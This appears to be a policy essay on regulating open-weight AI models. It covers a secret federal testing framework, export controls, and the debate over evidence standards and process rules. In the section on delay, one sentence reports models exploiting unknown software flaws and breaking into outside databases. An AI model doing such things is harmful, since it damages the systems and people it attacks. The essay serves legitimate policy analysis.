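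It is unclear whether the framework covers open models. Dahlkamp and colleagues reported on 5 August that it would exempt them. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) said that preparations were reportedly under way to bring powerful open models into the testing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) said in September that the White House had finalised the framework without publishing it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in mid-October that it was still unpublished and that outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

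Officials have good reasons to keep test questions secret, because developers could train for them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons hardly apply to the rule that sets which kinds of model are covered. If that rule is secret, a developer that doesn't know whether its open model is covered can't plan a release around the tests, and outsiders can't tell whether officials moved the threshold to spare a favoured company.

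Executive Order 14409 explicitly says that it gives no authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements for AI models, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for every customer worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

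NTIA had named export law as a possible way to restrict weights, so this was a version of its third step. It was also a good argument for preparing responses in advance. A restriction on foreigners became a global shutdown because nobody could tell foreigners from Americans. With closed models, a government can at least reverse such a mistake by lifting the restriction.

| Part of NTIA's plan | Position in December 2026 |
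|---|---|
| Testing and research inside government | Continuing on a small budget |
| Support for outside research | Continuing, partly through shared computing |
| Measuring how far open models trail closed ones | Carried out by the US centre at NIST in July 2026 |
| Compulsory audits, where appropriate | No federal rule; Illinois will require audits from 2028 |
| Indicators, thresholds and responses for many risks | In public, only a classified threshold for cyber ability |
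| Restricting models when a threshold trips | Export controls on two closed models; no federal ban on publishing weights |

The government has kept the parts of the plan that produce information, but it has not said publicly which results would change its policy on open models, or how.

### The case for waiting

Two months after NTIA's report, seventeen academics wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) that the evidence for any "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard. They feared that laws passed without a clear understanding of a risk could do more harm than good. The immediate background was SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that month.

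In the meantime, they wanted governments to act through research on marginal risk, more transparency, perhaps a registry of capable models, and an early warning system as soon as possible. They also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific ability or a demonstrated harm, to possible policies. This is much the same idea as NTIA's files, and it is attractive because people who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does.

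Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), took a harder line in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), arguing that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". According to Fortune (2024), he told a conference that month that a venture capitalist clearly has a bias and should take part in the debate without driving it. He admitted that he had driven the debate over the California bill.

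The position has strengths. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, so many harms need better enforcement more than new law. a16z has since argued for applying existing criminal, consumer and civil rights law to AI, and for new laws only where those fall short and the marginal risk is clearly defined. Rules written early can also become outdated quickly, as the federal definition based on parameter counts did within months.

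Transformer questioned the sudden popularity of "evidence-based policy". It said that many people calling for such policy doubted that AI could ever cause a catastrophe, and that in practice the phrase meant doing nothing about such risks until more evidence arrived. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about the California bill.

### Process rules and substantive rules

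Casper and colleagues replied in February 2025 that the demand for evidence does not distinguish between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, while process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation.

They say thin evidence can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see a government's lack of knowledge about a risk as a reason to adopt process rules now, requiring developers to test for the risk and report the results.

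Casper and colleagues also doubt that waiting would produce a balanced body of evidence. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they detect a model's openly racist statements more readily than subtler prejudice in its choice of words. Dangers without a precedent get even less attention. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and Casper and colleagues think that record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety because, by a standard calculation, nine successes in a row can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

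Their fifteen objectives fall into four groups:

| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Institutions | 1. A national institute that researches risks and tests systems |
| Documentation by developers | 2. Registration of advanced models; 3. intended uses and basic facts; 4. internal risk assessments; 5. independent risk assessments; 6. plans to reduce risks to society; 7. reports on use and effects after release; 8. security measures; 9. computing resources; 10. shutdown procedures |
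| Accountability | 11. Redacted documents for the public and full ones for the authorities; 12. power for courts to compare a defendant's documents with those of its peers; 14. protection for whistleblowers |
| Risk-reduction practices | 13. Labels on AI-generated content; 15. incident reports |

By the paper's count, the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen measures by February 2025 and partly adopted five more. The UK and the US had fully adopted only the first. No country had adopted the twelfth. American states have since filled several gaps. California's SB 53 requires risk summaries and incident reports, and it protects whistleblowers.

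Casper and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that fifteen duties are too great a burden. They reply that paperwork is much less of a burden than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out the most demanding duties, such as risk assessments.

The second objection is that process rules gradually lead to heavier regulation. The paper accepts that regulation and liability do expand over time, and that this can hurt companies, but replies that legislators would still have to find the evidence persuasive.

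That is a good answer to a company that fears what the evidence will show, but a weaker answer to the worry that officials will overreact to one alarming report taken out of context. Requiring each report to state its baseline would reduce that risk, because readers could see how much of the danger already existed.

### Learning from harm that has not happened

A government that may act only on harm it has already observed will always act too late when the harm is irreversible. In the California report of June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes prediction, simulation and historical comparison. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without seeing one explode.

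The report takes its lesson about timing from the early internet. By 1976, researchers had documented 339 computer crimes from a single year, with an average loss of $544,000, and were proposing ways to make systems more secure. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the machines on the internet, but it spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Companies went on building the commercial internet on the same insecure foundations, which became much harder to replace as more people depended on them.

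Delay can harm an industry as well as the public, as it did with tobacco. Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, but the first US warning labels didn't appear until 1966. Manufacturers knew of the danger from their own research while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. A 1998 legal settlement required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the following 25 years.

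Oil companies' researchers used models to project global warming with fair accuracy decades ago, long before most of the damage was visible. But they could draw on well-tested physics. No comparable theory converts an AI model's score on a cyber range into an estimate of how many companies will be hacked, so simulations of AI risk deserve less confidence than climate models did.

All of the report's examples, including shorter ones on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, concern dangers that turned out to be real. A fair sample would also include warnings that were followed by little harm. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for nine months because it feared misuse, then published it after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Historical cases can show how companies behave when they have something to hide, but a government can't learn from a handful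 of disasters how often early warnings are right. The report cautions that history never repeats precisely and that AI companies may have different motives.

### How the positions have moved

In July 2025 all seventeen academics, joined by three people who had worked on the California report, published a longer article in *Science*. It again emphasized credible evidence and marginal risk, and also warned that industries such as tobacco had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. It said that policy should help produce evidence faster. Stanford HAI, where several of the authors work, added that governments should help scientists reach a consensus and state openly where they remain uncertain.

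The article's recommendations were firmer than before. It recommended that governments encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers who act in good faith, and require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. These are process rules, and several match items on Casper and colleagues' list. The article also disclosed business interests that the 2024 statement had left out, including a part-time job at Meta and the executive chairmanship of Databricks.

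The seventeen academics now agree with Casper and colleagues on most of what governments should do first, though the two groups may still disagree about how much evidence a ban would need. Casper and colleagues thank two of the seventeen, Bommasani and Song, for discussions.

Casado's 2024 standard would delay even a new duty to disclose test results until the marginal risks were understood, because such a duty departs from existing regulation. But companies hold much of the information needed to understand those risks.

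### Who has to prove what

Both sides tend to argue about whether the evidence is strong enough without saying what "enough" depends on. A simple rule makes this explicit. If restricting a harmless model costs society C, and permitting a dangerous one costs H, a government that wants the lowest expected loss should restrict when the chance of danger is above:

C ÷ (C + H)

If restricting a harmless model costs $1 billion (C) and releasing a dangerous one costs $10 billion (H), the government should restrict a model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 9%. If "substantially outweigh" meant that the expected harm had to be twice the expected benefit, the threshold would rise to about 17%. Someone who insists on 95% certainty is assuming that restricting a harmless model costs 19 times as much as releasing a dangerous one. That assumption could be right for a minor risk, but it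 would be odd for a risk as serious as a pandemic.

The same rule explains why process regulation needs less evidence. If an unnecessary report costs $1 million and the lack of a necessary one costs $100 million, a 1% chance that the report will matter is enough to justify requiring it.

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on risks from far more advanced AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. They are right that such estimates are often little better than guesses. But a government that declines to act is also guessing that the probability is too low to justify action, and writing the estimates down lets other people challenge them.

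The plans and proposals differ on who should bear the burden of proof. NTIA put it on the government, saying that restrictions on weights should require significant evidence of risk. Casado puts it on anyone who wants a new rule. Drug regulation puts it on the manufacturer, who must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Applying that standard to every open model would be excessive, since most are small and a university could rarely afford the trials. It makes more sense for the few open models that match an ability that has already crossed a threshold in closed models. Their developers could reasonably be required to show what the release would add.

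### What delay costs

The argument for waiting is stronger for closed models, because a government can often act on them later at about the same cost. Suppose a model adds $100 million of fraud a year, and a government takes a year to be sure of it. If the model is closed, the government can then order the developer to fix it, and the delay has cost $100 million. If the weights are public, the fraud continues until banks adapt. If that takes five years, the fraud totals $500 million, and the government lost control over most of it on the day of release.

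Delay also does less harm where small harms come before large ones. In cybersecurity, waiting has so far produced evidence with only modest harm. *Trust but Verify* noted in November 2026 that risks which had been hypothetical a year earlier were now documented, with models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases. A biological attack might come without such warning, so the first convincing evidence could be the catastrophe itself. A government can therefore consistently wait for observed harm before regulating AI-written scams while accepting laboratory tests and expert judgement as sufficient evidence for pandemics.

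Acting early has its own drawbacks. A restriction deprives people of a useful model, and a bad law can last for decades because repealing it takes another majority. The 2024 statement's concern about hard-to-reverse commitments was justified, but releasing a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse in this debate. A 60-day hold that ends automatically is easier to undo than a law or a release.

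Another weakness of Casado's condition is that nobody can say when it has been met. Models change faster than researchers can finish trials, so somebody could always ask for one more study. A government that decides to wait should therefore name the study it is waiting for, the result that would change its mind, and the date on which it will decide anyway.

### Whether process rules are cheap for everyone

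Casper and colleagues' reply about burden relies on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to do, which is weak evidence of the burden on a company with 30 staff. If the paperwork takes two specialists at $350,000 each, it costs a developer with $50 billion in revenue about 0.0014% of that revenue, but a start-up with a $10 million budget 7% of its budget. Burdensome requirements could therefore unfairly favour established companies, as the California report warns.

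The secret federal framework creates a similar problem without imposing any legal duty. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that only big companies had read it by September, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A group from both the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Publishing it would cost almost nothing and would help small developers more than most exemptions could.

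Some process rules also fit open models badly. The developer of an open model can't report how people use copies it can't see (objective 7), and users can remove labels from a downloaded model's output (objective 13). A description of how the developer protects its weights (objective 8) is useful only before release. A law that treated a missing usage report as a violation would turn a process rule into a ban on publishing weights. Objective 10 avoids this problem by covering only systems that remain under the developer's control, and the others should have a similar limit.

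Liability adds a less visible cost. If courts can use the documents, as Casper and colleagues want, a report could lead to lawsuits. A large company can insure itself or settle, but a small open developer might decide not to publish its model, even if the model is harmless.

The delay caused by compulsory testing can matter more to a developer than the money spent on it. If an open developer is only three months ahead of its rivals, two months of testing would use up most of that lead. A government could reduce the delay by running the tests itself, at public expense, while the developer finishes its own. It could also promise to let the developer release the model if officials miss their deadline, provided the model stays below every threshold already on file.

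The $500 million revenue test in the state laws spares small companies most of these costs, but it also exempts some developers whose open models a government would most like to know about. It would be better to ask every developer for a one-page registration and a few standard test results, and to reserve audits and long reports for models that come close to a threshold, whatever their developer earns. If a small developer's model comes close, the public should pay for the independent test, because the public needs the result and the developer may have no revenue.
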